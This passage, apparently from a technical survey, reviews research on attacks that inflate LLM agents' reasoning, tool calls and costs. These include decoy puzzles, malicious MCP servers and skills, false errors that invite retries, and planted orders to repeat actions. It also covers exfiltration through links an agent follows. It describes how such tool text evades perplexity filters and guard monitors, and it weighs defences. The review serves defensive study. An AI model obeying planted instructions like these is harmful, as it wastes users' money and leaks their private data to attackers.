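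In *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker queries a model service directly and searches for prompts that produce long responses, using the length of each response to adjust the next attempt. On the researchers' own server with 16 processors, five attack requests a minute cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal and raised delay up to a hundredfold. *ReasoningBomb* trains a model to write short, natural-looking puzzles, which led to six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) lengthens reasoning through the role that the prompt assigns to the model. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues) requires even more access because the attacker poisons the model's fine-tuning data. A trigger phrase in the prompt then made the model's reasoning more than 17 times longer on one mathematics benchmark.

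The page's author in the hotel example has none of this control, and the multiples don't carry over. A planted text has to compete with the user's question and the rest of the page, and the agent must still finish the task. When Kumar and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on o1 with FreshQA questions, reasoning rose only from 920 to about 1,100 tokens, while accuracy fell to 80% and the score for keeping to the question fell to 50%. OverThink reached 13,500 tokens with no loss on either score. Kumar and colleagues created OverThink, so the comparison needs independent confirmation, but it is plausible that ReasoningBomb works less well as planted text because its prompts were trained to be the whole request.

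Two findings should carry over to agents. First, models reason at length about contradictory or incomplete problems, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on all four models. Contradictory cancellation terms could have a similar effect on an agent without giving it any instruction. None of these experiments tested that, but such terms would be harder to filter than a decoy, since honest pages also contain contradictions. Second, long responses slow down a shared server, whether they come from a malicious prompt or from an ordinary user's agent reading a planted page.

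### Caps and effort settings

A cap on reasoning works without detecting the attack, so disguising the decoy doesn't help the attacker get past it, but the cap can also stop legitimate work. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a question's minimum sufficient budget as the smallest amount of reasoning with which the model reaches a correct answer. A cap below that amount makes the model fail, while a cap above it may save money without reducing accuracy. It can even improve accuracy, since the tested models often had the correct answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) likewise cites studies in which accuracy does not rise steadily with reasoning length.

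A cap on reasoning tokens is hard to set because easy questions with a decoy and hard ones without one overlap in length. On o1, Olympiad problems took 6,259 reasoning tokens on average, and factual questions with a decoy took 7,150. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary MATH problems took Qwen3-Thinking 3,618 tokens on average and up to 9,016. A cap high enough for these math problems would also allow most or all of the extra tokens a decoy causes.

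A narrow agent is easier to protect. If it only looks up facts, a cap of 2,000 tokens leaves ample room above o1's usual 570 and limits the increase to about 3.5-fold. But the model may reach the cap while it is still solving the decoy. The user then pays for an incomplete or empty response, so the attack causes a visible failure instead of only a hidden cost. Software that controls the model can force an answer by inserting the marker that ends reasoning. That may be good enough for a fact stated on the page, but it is less likely to work for a murder mystery, because the model would have spent its reasoning on the wrong problem.

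A high cap on response length protects a server less than it appears to. Liu and colleagues simulated a service that capped responses at 32,000 tokens and in which 10% of requests were ReasoningBomb attacks. The attacks used 64.3% of computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. These proportions imply that an average attack request used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

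Many providers also let customers choose a reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. This setting guides the model but doesn't impose a fixed number of tokens. When Kumar and colleagues varied it on o1, the generic decoy produced the following averages:

| Effort | Without decoy | With decoy | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7 |
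| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6 |

Under attack, o1 used half as many tokens at low effort as at high effort, but still six times as many as it used at high effort without a decoy. This test covers only o1, which is several generations old. The results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 don't separate effort levels, so it's unclear whether low effort limits token use any better in current models.

Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the allowance from the user's question alone, because planted text could otherwise make the system choose a higher effort. This works well for the hotel search, where the question is a simple comparison, but less well for software repair, where it is hard to judge the difficulty of a bug from a one-line request to fix it. The agent learns how hard the bug is from the files it reads, some of which an attacker may have written.

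## Tools and skills that prolong a task while completing it

A decoy on a web page usually affects only one model call, so the model can generate at most M tokens, the output limit for a call. Someone who runs a tool can get past that limit by making the agent call the tool repeatedly. If the tool spreads one lookup over n calls, the model can generate up to nM tokens, and each call can look like an ordinary step towards the result.

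Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool provider runs an MCP server, either on the user's machine or as a remote service. The server supplies each tool's name, plain-language description and list of inputs, and responds to the model's calls. A malicious operator can therefore influence the model both before it picks a tool and after every call.

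The model generates a tool's inputs, so they count as output tokens, and a tool that requires long inputs can fill the output limit on every call. The harness also resends the text of each call on later turns, which adds M × n(n − 1)/2 input tokens over n calls with a limit of M tokens each. Six calls with a limit of 16,384 tokens use 98,304 output tokens and add 245,760 input tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices without caching, the output costs about $1.97 and the added input about $0.98, while the output of a single call at the limit costs $0.33.

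### A server that withholds the result

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned benign MCP servers into malicious ones that work this way. Suppose the hotel agent uses such a server to look up cancellation terms. The model generates a normal call, but the server replies that the lookup is still in progress. The reply requests another call that includes the next step number and a long list of numbers, which it describes as a calibration sequence. The list serves only to make the call longer. If the model abbreviates it, the server returns a correction and the step number stays the same. After the last step, the server returns the cancellation terms exactly as the original server would have.

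The attacker changes only the parts of the tool's text that the model reads, such as input descriptions, progress notices and error messages. The tool keeps its name and returns the same final result. The attacker doesn't change the user's request, the model or the harness, and the attack starts only when the agent chooses the tool for a legitimate reason.

The wording matters because a model may skip steps or shorten the list. Zhou and colleagues state the attacker's problem as follows:

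maximise E[C(θ)], subject to P(the task succeeds) ≥ p_min

Here θ is the server's text, C is the number of output tokens in a run, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. The attacker looks for a good θ with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more trials on branches that have done well. Each point in the tree is a version of the text, and each branch applies one of 16 small edits. The search first finds wording that makes the model go through the steps in order, then wording that makes it write the full list. A trial receives a reward of α for completing the steps and, only then, a further β if the lists are long enough. Successful versions become starting points for later searches.

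### Results on six models

The tests used 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tasks for tool-using models. Each request needed only one tool. The agent was a modified version of Qwen-Agent, an open-source harness, and the tools returned fixed placeholder results instead of live data. M was 16,384 tokens. In the table, "success" under attack means the agent both went through the long series of steps and completed the task.

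| Model | ToolBench output tokens, normal / attacked | BFCL output tokens, normal / attacked | ToolBench success, normal / attacked | BFCL success, normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 / 81,830 | 195 / 77,052 | 98.1% / 96.2% | 100% / 93.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 / 65,273 | 770 / 67,585 | 94.6% / 80.5% | 98.5% / 82.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 / 63,694 | 389 / 67,656 | 95.0% / 83.1% | 88.8% / 83.3% |
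| Mistral Large | 127 / 61,354 | 87 / 57,255 | 90.8% / 81.2% | 83.8% / 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 / 65,546 | 157 / 68,464 | 86.6% / 78.9% | 95.4% / 76.3% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 / 85,037 | 950 / 90,298 | 90.4% / 84.3% | 98.0% / 92.4% |

The headline 658-fold increase is Mistral Large's result on BFCL, where the attack raised token use from 87 to 57,255, the lowest attacked total in the table. Seed-32B generated many more tokens under attack, but its increase on ToolBench was the smallest, about 66-fold, because it also used more tokens without the attack.

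Zhou and colleagues describe the 658-fold increase as a rise in cost per query, but it counts only output tokens. The total bill rises less because normal runs also include charges for input tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, Mistral's token counts would raise the bill roughly 50-fold, from about 4 cents to $2.09 without caching, or from about 3 cents to $1.49 with it. These estimates assume that each run starts with 5,000 tokens of context and that the attack increases the number of model calls from two to seven.

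Success rates fell by 2 to 19 percentage points, so for some models the drop was larger than "near normal" suggests. The true loss may be smaller, because a run counts as a failure of the attack if the agent answered correctly without going through the steps. Most users would still get a correct answer and have no reason to complain.

The attack worked without the tree search, but the search improved it. A fixed, handwritten template produced about 33,000 to 71,000 output tokens, with success rates of 50% to 89%. On ToolBench, the search raised Qwen's average from 37,425 tokens to 65,273 and its success rate from 51.3% to 80.5%.

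### Energy, memory and other users

As noted earlier, energy use in these tests rose 100- to 560-fold, and KV cache occupancy was 35–74%, compared with typically less than 1% in normal runs. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, energy use rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The tests used a single machine with eight GPUs handling 25 requests at once. A large provider that received a few such requests among thousands of ordinary ones would see a smaller effect.

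The attack would also have slowed other users' work on that machine. When Zhou and colleagues ran a harmless task alongside the attacked agents, its throughput in tokens per second fell by about half on average, and by 35% to 66% depending on the model and test set. OverThink, the decoy attack, had much less effect in the same test because its single long call ended sooner and released its memory.

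### Filters and monitors

Zhou and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Such filters can catch attacks made of odd character sequences, but the malicious tool text was highly predictable. It scored 11 to 15, depending on the model used, while the threshold derived from benign tool descriptions ranged from 39 to 94, so the filter would not flag it.

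Zhou and colleagues also prompted the agent's model to check its own behaviour, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the full record of each run. Each of the three flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. They flagged OverThink much more often, although Llama Guard missed the decoy in OverThink's own tests. Unlike those tests, Zhou and colleagues put the decoy in the user's request and showed the monitors the whole run. Long lists written to satisfy a tool evidently look more like part of the job than an unrelated puzzle does.

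### Clawdrain on a working agent

The simulated agents had no general-purpose tools that could shorten the work. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested the same kind of attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with skills. They wrote a malicious skill for fetching BBC headlines. Its instructions described a procedure for checking that the data were fresh, and its script returned the same three kinds of reply as the malicious MCP server: an instruction to continue, an instruction to correct the list, or the result. They wrote the text by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the procedure and in one run described it as "fascinatingly complex".

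They tested three settings, from two steps with 50 numbers each to five steps with 2,000 numbers each. The table compares an ordinary request with the most demanding setting.

| Model | Input tokens, normal / attacked | Output tokens, normal / attacked | Cost, normal / attacked | Correct result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 / 218,697 | 267 / 1,273 | $0.019 / $0.286 | Yes |
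| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 / 154,844 | 719 / 3,667 | $0.008 / $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 / 310,394 | 343 / 5,333 | $0.187 / $1.011 | No |

Input tokens rose 2.7- to 16.4-fold across all settings. The six- to sevenfold rise still given in the paper's abstract is for successful attacks in tests with Gemini alone. The costs are upper limits because they leave out discounts for cached input, which made up about 91% of Gemini's input in the attacked run.

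The agents avoided writing out most of the numbers themselves. Five lists of 2,000 numbers would take at least 10,000 output tokens, but Gemini generated only 1,273. It wrote parts of the lists itself, then switched to a short program that produced them. DeepSeek used a program early on, and its input tokens stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 times normal regardless of the lists' length. The remaining overhead came mostly from rereading the context at each extra step.

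Dong and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by adding a value that changed at every step, so that an old list would no longer work, but DeepSeek's next program read the new value.

An agent's attempts to recover from an attack can also add to the cost of a run. In the hardest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window, and the harness compressed the earlier text. The run cost more than five times as much as an ordinary request and never produced the headlines. In the two easier settings, the model returned the right result for $0.80 and $0.74.

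Whether a user notices the extra work depends on the interface. One successful Gemini run made nine extra model calls and took 56 seconds longer than normal. A chat window that shows every tool call would reveal the extra calls, a terminal that prints only short progress messages might not, and a scheduled task would leave traces only in logs and on the bill. That run used 8.9 times as many tokens as its baseline, while the main results report a factor of 16.4 for the same setting, so the factor depends a lot on the run and the baseline chosen.

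OpenClaw also adds the instruction file of every enabled skill to every model call, even when the task doesn't involve that skill. A very long file would raise the cost of all the user's work, though Dong and colleagues did not measure this. *PhantomSkill* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement, common among coding agents, in which the model first receives only a skill's name and description and the harness loads the rest when needed.

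### Skills that demand too much checking

A malicious skill can prolong a task by prescribing more work than the task requires. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) had a language model rewrite 50 real skills for coding agents so that they called for longer reports, repeated quality checks or retries after invented errors. They tried 15 kinds of rewriting per skill, then refined the best one in five rounds using records of what the agent had done.

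In one case, a user wanted the experiences in a meditation log sorted under four headings. Codex with GPT-5.5 ran three commands using the original skill, and the task cost $0.21. Using the rewritten skill, it ran 28 commands and edited files ten times, and the task cost $5.41.

The best rewrite of each skill multiplied total tokens by 5.4 to 10.1 on average, depending on the agent and model, and by 75.9 in the most extreme case. For Codex with GPT-5.5, tokens rose 6.0-fold on average, but the total cost rose only about 3.5-fold, from $133 to $464, partly because an average of ratios gives a 20-cent task as much weight as a $10 one. Zheng and Chen also chose the best of about 20 attempts for each skill, so some of the increase may be luck. But when they reused ten of the rewritten skills unchanged on new inputs, the skills kept 92% of their effect on average.

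Task completion, as judged by a language model, rose slightly in three of the four set-ups and fell from 94% to 88% in the fourth. An agent that checks its work six times may produce a good answer, so a malicious skill that causes this repetition is hard to tell from a merely cautious one.

Cruder tools do more visible damage. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious MCP tools to a set of normal ones. The malicious tools' replies sent the agent back to earlier stages or on to side tasks, with no guarantee that the work would end. In the coding agent Qwen-Code, MiniMax-M2's average token use rose 142-fold, from 45,900 to 6.5 million. Some runs used up their budget and produced no output. With a simpler agent, accuracy on science questions hardly changed for most models, but three models fell below 10% on the programming test HumanEval. A user would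 quickly notice such failures, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to return the real result eventually.

*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, ICML 2026 poster) rewrites the user's request and leaves the tools unchanged. It uses language models to find rewordings that keep the meaning but lead the agent to make more tool calls. With a limit of 15 calls, the six tested models made between 1.0 and 3.3 extra calls on average, and accuracy fell by less than three points. The effect is much smaller than that of a malicious server, and the attacker must change the request before the agent receives it, which someone who only writes a web page or tool normally can't do.

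### Getting the tool installed

An attacker must first get someone to install a malicious server or skill. Publishing one is easy, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that skills spread through public channels such as GitHub and ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of the registry. *SKILLLITE* also cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The two figures are hard to compare because the survey counted only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had confirmed. Both show that attackers can publish malicious skills, but not how often anyone uses a skill to run up costs. The threats found in the survey included stolen passwords and remote control of the victim's computer.

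Once the tool is installed, the agent must still choose it. Zhou and colleagues assumed that it would, and tested only requests that reliably led to a call. An agent may have several tools for the same job, but an attacker can influence the choice through the tool's description. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists enticing descriptions and false claims of premium quality among the known methods. It also describes servers that falsely present additional functions as prerequisites for the one the agent needs, a tactic that could lengthen a task by itself.

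### Vetting, pinning and cost records

An operator can inspect a tool before installing it, but a review aimed at theft or sabotage may pass a tool that only wastes effort, so the reviewer also has to ask whether each step is necessary. A hotel lookup that needs a list of 2,000 numbers should fail this review, and a harness could block such calls by limiting the length of each tool's inputs. Repeated quality checks are harder to judge from the tool's text. The operator can learn more by running the tool on a few known tasks and comparing the tokens, calls and time with those of another tool for the same job. These trials cost money for every new tool, and a remote server could return results promptly during the trial and delay them later.

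Pinning a tool or skill to its approved version prevents some later changes. The harness stores a copy of the tool's description or the skill's files and blocks any different version until someone has reviewed it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in version pinning for tool descriptions, so a server can behave differently after an audit. An operator who pins versions must also review every legitimate update, and may run old software with known faults in the meantime. Pinning works best for a skill whose files are all on the user's machine. A remote server can change its replies while keeping the approved description, and the progress notices in Zhou and colleagues' attack arrive in the replies.

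The harness therefore needs to keep measuring after installation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends tracking the cumulative cost of each session and watching for repetitive tool calls. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with a record of normal runs. For a tool, the record could include how many calls it takes to return a usable result and how long the model's inputs are. The number of calls is particularly useful because an agent that generates the lists with a program, as in Clawdrain, still has to go through the steps.

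Such a record would easily reveal a 66-fold rise in output tokens. It would be much less reliable for detecting the less than threefold increase that Clawdrain caused on DeepSeek, since token use for a legitimate task can vary by a factor of two between runs. A new tool would also have no earlier runs to compare against, and if a tool had been malicious from the start, its inflated token use would appear normal.

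Automatically stopping a run when it uses more tokens than past runs can also leave the task unfinished. Zheng and Chen cut off agents with malicious skills at twice the output tokens of a normal run. Total token use fell to between 1.2 and 1.4 times normal, but the agents completed only 48% to 68% of tasks, compared with 80% to 92% when the same attacks ran without a cap. The agents had spent much of their allowance on unnecessary checks before the task was done. A harness that instead removed the suspect skill and restarted the task would repeat some of the work, but the second attempt would have its full allowance.

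## Loops, retries and growing task lists triggered by data

An attacker who operates a malicious tool can prolong a run because they control the response to every call. An attacker who controls only a web page, a database record or an error message has less influence, but can still trigger extra work that the agent's own loop continues. The data may contain a reported error that seems worth a retry, an instruction to repeat actions, or more items to investigate than the task needs.

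### False errors that invite retries

Retrying is usually sensible, because websites time out, databases reject malformed queries, and an agent that gave up at the first error would finish few tasks. Suppose the hotel's page shows "Terms still loading, please reload" instead of its cancellation terms. The harness adds the notice to the context, the model generates the same request again, and the server returns the same notice. If the server can vary its replies, it might report a timeout, a missing date and then an unsupported currency, so that each new attempt seems to correct something. Chen and colleagues call this an error-induced agentic loop. In their threat model, the attacker can alter documents, records and error messages but not the harness, and can use them to make the agent change its inputs or form new plans as well as simply retry.

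A failed attempt costs far more than its short error message suggests, because it adds a whole model call. Take the earlier run of T = 20 turns, which starts with c = 5,000 tokens and grows by g = 1,000 per turn. Suppose the tool call in turn k fails R times before it succeeds, and each failure adds e tokens to the context. The extra input is:

R(c + g(k − 1)) + eR(R + 1)/2 + eR(T − k)

The first term is the existing context, which the harness resends for every retry. The other two count the failed calls and error messages that the model rereads, first during the retries and then for the rest of the run. With 20 retries of 300 tokens each (200 for the call and 100 for the message), the attack adds 305,000 input tokens if it starts in turn 3 and 515,000 if it starts in turn 18. Retries add more input late in a run because there is more context to resend, unlike an oversized tool result, which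 adds the most when it arrives early. The retries that start in turn 18 add slightly more input than the 30,000-token page planted in turn 3, although the attacker supplies only 2,000 tokens of error messages.

At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, 515,000 extra input tokens cost $2.06 without caching and about 13 cents with it. The larger risk is a loop that goes far beyond 20 retries. If the model controls the retries, it may stop after a few attempts and report to the user that the page is broken, but ordinary program code will continue until its condition is met or a limit stops it. For example, a harness may use a parser to check that the model's answer follows a fixed format, and retry if the check fails. A record containing a value that the check never accepts could make every attempt fail.

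### Missing limits in published agents

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 public repositories of Python agents for loops of this kind. Their scanner traces how a program can return to a model call, a tool call or another agent, including by routes that exist only in the settings of an agent framework. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole route. The scanner reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

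None of the 68 loops had an effective limit, although many had an exit condition. In Bisheng, an agent platform, one loop keeps calling the model until a reply doesn't request a tool, and adds each web search request to the context. An assistant published by NVIDIA retries whenever the model returns an empty answer, each time adding a line that requests a real one. LiteRAG's planner requests new plans until its parser accepts one, and ignores the parser's errors. Limiting a nested agent's turns may not be enough either, because an outer loop can still start that agent repeatedly.

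Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the confirmed loops, repeated tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents without a turn limit for 14. In 28 cases, tool results could keep a retry going, so anyone who can write those results has the most direct control. In 26, whether the loop stopped depended on the model's output. These causes overlap, and 19 of the loops also enlarged the context as they ran.

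The affected projects make up only 0.7% of the repositories, probably in part because common frameworks already provide limits on turns or iterations. The true share is probably higher, since two other LLM-based searches of a subset of the projects found seven loops that the scanner had missed. The scanner also uses a language model to discard false alarms, and two repeat runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68 loops. The count leaves out loops with a generous limit, which could still waste a lot of money before stopping. However, Hou and colleagues confirmed the loops by reading code, without running attacks, so they did not establish how many an outsider could trigger.

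### Orders to repeat an action

An attacker can also plant an instruction to repeat the last action or do something irrelevant. This is prompt injection, but the action itself can be harmless. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, tested such instructions on 144 tasks, using a second language model to simulate the replies of more than 300 tools. They ended each user request with an instruction to repeat the previous action 100 times, then measured how often the agent failed to complete its task.

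| Model running the agent | Failure rate, no attack | Failure rate, order to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

An instruction to take an irrelevant action had less effect, raising GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate to 26.4%. All of these figures apply only when the attacker can write in the user's own request, which the author of a page or email cannot do.

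The researchers also built two working agents, one that handles Gmail messages and one that analyses tables stored as CSV files. When they put the malicious order in the user's request, the repetition attack succeeded in 90% of cases on the Gmail agent and 85% on the CSV agent. When they put the order in an incoming email instead, the repetition attack succeeded in only 20% of cases, while the attack that triggers an irrelevant action succeeded in 60%. Neither attack worked through a CSV file, even when the file contained only the planted order. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suspect that the email agent is more susceptible because its job is to read messages and act on them, whereas the CSV agent mainly calculates.

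An agent that resists the attack can still pass it on to another agent. When the researchers controlled a CSV agent that sent its results to a Gmail agent, they caused repetition in 80% of cases and irrelevant actions in 75%. With two Gmail agents, the rates were 30% and 50%. The attacker needs direct access to the first agent, so these rates don't apply to someone who can only plant a file.

A model asked to look for harmful instructions flagged every complete prompt that contained an order to steal data, but none that contained an order to repeat or to do something irrelevant. When asked about deliberate malfunction instead, it flagged 20% of the prompts with an order to repeat, and still none with an order to do something irrelevant.

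These experiments measured failed tasks and did not report tokens or money, so they are weak evidence about cost. The models are also several generations old, and the attacks already worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5-Turbo. An agent that repeats an action until it reaches its iteration limit also leaves the user with an obvious failure. *OTora*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, instead develops attacks that increase reasoning or tool use while the agent still completes its task. It automatically searches for short trigger texts that lead an agent to call a chosen tool, even when the attacker cannot see inside the model.

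### Sources that keep offering more work

A growing task list needs neither an error nor an order. Suppose that every page an agent opens suggests b new topics, and the agent looks up all of them to a depth of d levels. The first level takes b calls, the second b², and the total is:

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1), for b > 1

| Depth | 3 topics per page | 5 topics per page | 10 topics per page |
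|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 39 | 155 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 120 | 780 | 11,110 |
| 5 | 363 | 3,905 | 111,110 |

With five topics per page and a depth of four, 625 of the 780 calls happen at the last level, so stopping one level earlier avoids 80% of them. A further-reading list with five entries wouldn't look unusual on any page.

Forcepoint's simulated research assistant followed this pattern until it reached an arbitrary limit of 500 calls, each assumed to cost two cents. If each page added five new topics, an agent would pass 500 calls partway through the fourth level, and nothing in the source would make it stop there.

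A fixed price per call also leaves out the cost of the growing context. If a single agent makes 155 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the starting 5,000, the cached input costs about $3.31 on Opus 5.5, or 2.1 cents per call, which is close to Forcepoint's assumption. For 780 calls, the cached input would cost about $65, or 8.4 cents per call, provided the context window could hold the 784,000 tokens of the last call. Some harnesses avoid such long contexts by giving each topic to a separate sub-agent with a fresh context. Each call is then cheaper, but no single context window fills up and stops the run.

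Real sources rarely grow this neatly. Benign pages often link to each other, so a harness that records which addresses it has opened can skip many of them. The model may also skip later topics that have little to do with the question. An attacker can get around the address check by generating a new address for every link, and can make the model less likely to skip topics by keeping each one close to the user's request. Forcepoint's simulation doesn't show how often current models would follow such a list on a live website.

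Open-ended research tasks are the most exposed. A comparison of three hotels has an obvious end, but a user who asks for everything relevant to a medical condition cannot easily say how many pages are enough. Checking for repeated calls won't catch the problem, because every topic is new. Hou and colleagues' scanner would also miss it, because it excludes runs whose lack of progress depends on the meaning of the text.

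### Filling the agent's memory and disk

Extra downloads and stored results also take up space on the machine that runs the harness. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents for this weakness. Their tool, AgentDoS, first searches an agent's code for places where it stores data without a size limit. A language model then writes requests that lead the agent to those places, and rewrites them to use more memory or disk space. AgentDoS reports a flaw when the agent stops responding. It found 36 flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, 15 of which have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

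How an attacker exploits a flaw depends on how long the agent keeps the data. If the agent frees memory after each answer, the attacker must exhaust it within one request, for example by having the agent load the same large page a thousand times. A conversation history can grow over many requests until the session ends, and files that the agent never deletes can build up across sessions. One agent limited each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 MB, and each session to about ten requests. But its downloads stayed on the disk after each session, so an attacker could open new sessions until the disk was full.

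The attacker in these tests was a user who sent requests to the agent, so the results do not directly measure what planted content can do. Some requests pointed the agent to hostile files, including pages of about 30 GB and an HTML file nested some 15 million levels deep. Deep nesting can make a common HTML parser use excessive memory. An agent that followed a link to such a file during an ordinary task would run the same risk, although Luo and colleagues didn't test this. A larger server would take longer to fill than those in the tests, which had only the minimum hardware each agent required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if the agent's developers had not specified a minimum.

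AutoGPT's developers responded to one of the flaws by limiting downloads to 100 MB each and 1 GB per working directory. The agent now deletes this directory after the task. However, a literature review may legitimately need hundreds of papers. Developers told the researchers that they tend to keep all files because they cannot easily predict which ones an agent will need later.

### Accidents, attacks and real cases

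An agent can overspend just as badly without an attacker. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers describes the DN42 incident, in which an autonomous agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours. Cloud bills lag about a day behind spending, so an operator who relies on them may learn of a runaway agent only after it has finished.

Logs would show the excess sooner, but often not its cause. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording server errors, prompt sizes, and the tokens and cost of each request. A real outage and a false error message can produce the same log entries: a tool call, an error, another call and a longer prompt. A badly organised website can send an agent through as many pages as a hostile one. In each case the agent uses permitted tools for the user's task, and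 the logs don't record why the source returned what it did.

Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills most of an agent's storage and then leaves. When the next user downloads an ordinary file, the agent crashes, and that user appears from the logs to have caused the failure.

Accidental loops occur in practice. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint about an infinite loop caused by a delegation setting in CrewAI, a framework for groups of agents, and a 2026 report of a LangGraph agent that looped until it reached its limit. There is much less evidence of deliberate attacks through data. The experiments on Gmail and CSV agents took place in test set-ups, and Forcepoint had not yet seen its scenario in the wild when SC Media reported on the simulation. Wiggers also describes a real attack that left a three-person agency with a $14,000 bill in one day, but the attackers used stolen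 access keys to call Claude models directly, rather than planting content.

An operator needs the text that started the extra work, as well as the number of calls, to tell an attack from an accident. With a copy of each tool result, they can check whether the service had an outage when it reported an error, or whether a site shows other visitors the same list of topics. Keeping those copies creates a privacy risk, because they may include the user's emails, files and calendar.

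## What an agent's web requests reveal to the sites it visits

The hotel's server logs an agent's requests even if the agent never fills in a form. In explicit exfiltration, the agent puts private text into a request. But requests that contain nothing private can still reveal private information if that information affects whether the agent makes them, which pages it chooses, or the number, order, timing or size of the requests. For example, an agent that knows its user's diagnosis can leak it just by following the hotel's link for hospital patients.

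*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates internal exposure, where private data influence the agent's work, from external leakage, where an outsider can recover the data from something the agent makes visible. The hotel can see the effect of the diagnosis if it changes which page the agent opens, but not if it changes only the wording of the agent's answer to its user.

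### Private text in the address

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured explicit exfiltration from an assistant that automatically loads a preview of any web address the user mentions. They planted instructions in a page's title, description, body or link text, telling the agent to send a secret from its context to their server as part of a web address. The user had only asked for a summary. The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and its final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. It never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

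Lan and colleagues' set-up favoured the attacker because they tested one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, placed the secret directly in its context and gave it minimal standing instructions. The leak is also comparatively easy to look for, because the request contains all or part of the secret. In a smaller test, the agent leaked nothing when the harness blocked addresses containing words such as "password", or blocked every site not on an approved list.

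### Secrets spelt out in links

An agent can also spell out a secret by following links that someone else has written. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul attacked Anthropic's Claude this way. Claude's page-loading tool accepted only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already loaded, so the model couldn't compose an address containing the user's name. Paul built a site with a link for each letter on its pages, and told AI assistants to find their user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has loaded.

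According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company's agents automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already found on the public web. For any other address, the agent must try another site or get the user's approval. This makes it hard to put new private text into an address, but the agent's choice among known addresses can still reveal information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker could assign one indexed page to each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and adds that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this weakness.

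Search queries can fall between explicit and implicit leaks. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that combine a company's internal documents with web searches. Each query may look harmless, but someone who sees them all can infer what the agent is investigating and some of what the documents contain.

Paul's attack still depended on a strange instruction, which a model might refuse to follow. A site doesn't need such an instruction if it offers links that the agent has a good reason to choose between.

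### SNOOP and a question about influenza

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built SNOOP, an attack of this kind. The attacker runs a website and can add a reference link or pop-up to a page on another site that the agent visits during its task. They see every request to their own site but no traffic to other sites. They can't change the agent or its model, and they don't know the user's question or the topic of the page that carries their link.

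In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent splits the question into subtasks on deaths, severity, immune response and risk factors. While working on immune response, it opens a medical page and follows the planted link to the attacker's site. The site offers two references, one on clinical outcomes and one on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the one on mechanisms, which leads to a page with a choice between immune response and the development of the disease, and it chooses immune response.

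After two ordinary page requests, the attacker knows that the agent is researching immune response as a biological mechanism, but not yet that the question concerns influenza or children. If the agent returns while working on other subtasks, the pages it chooses can reveal more of the question.

### Six channels

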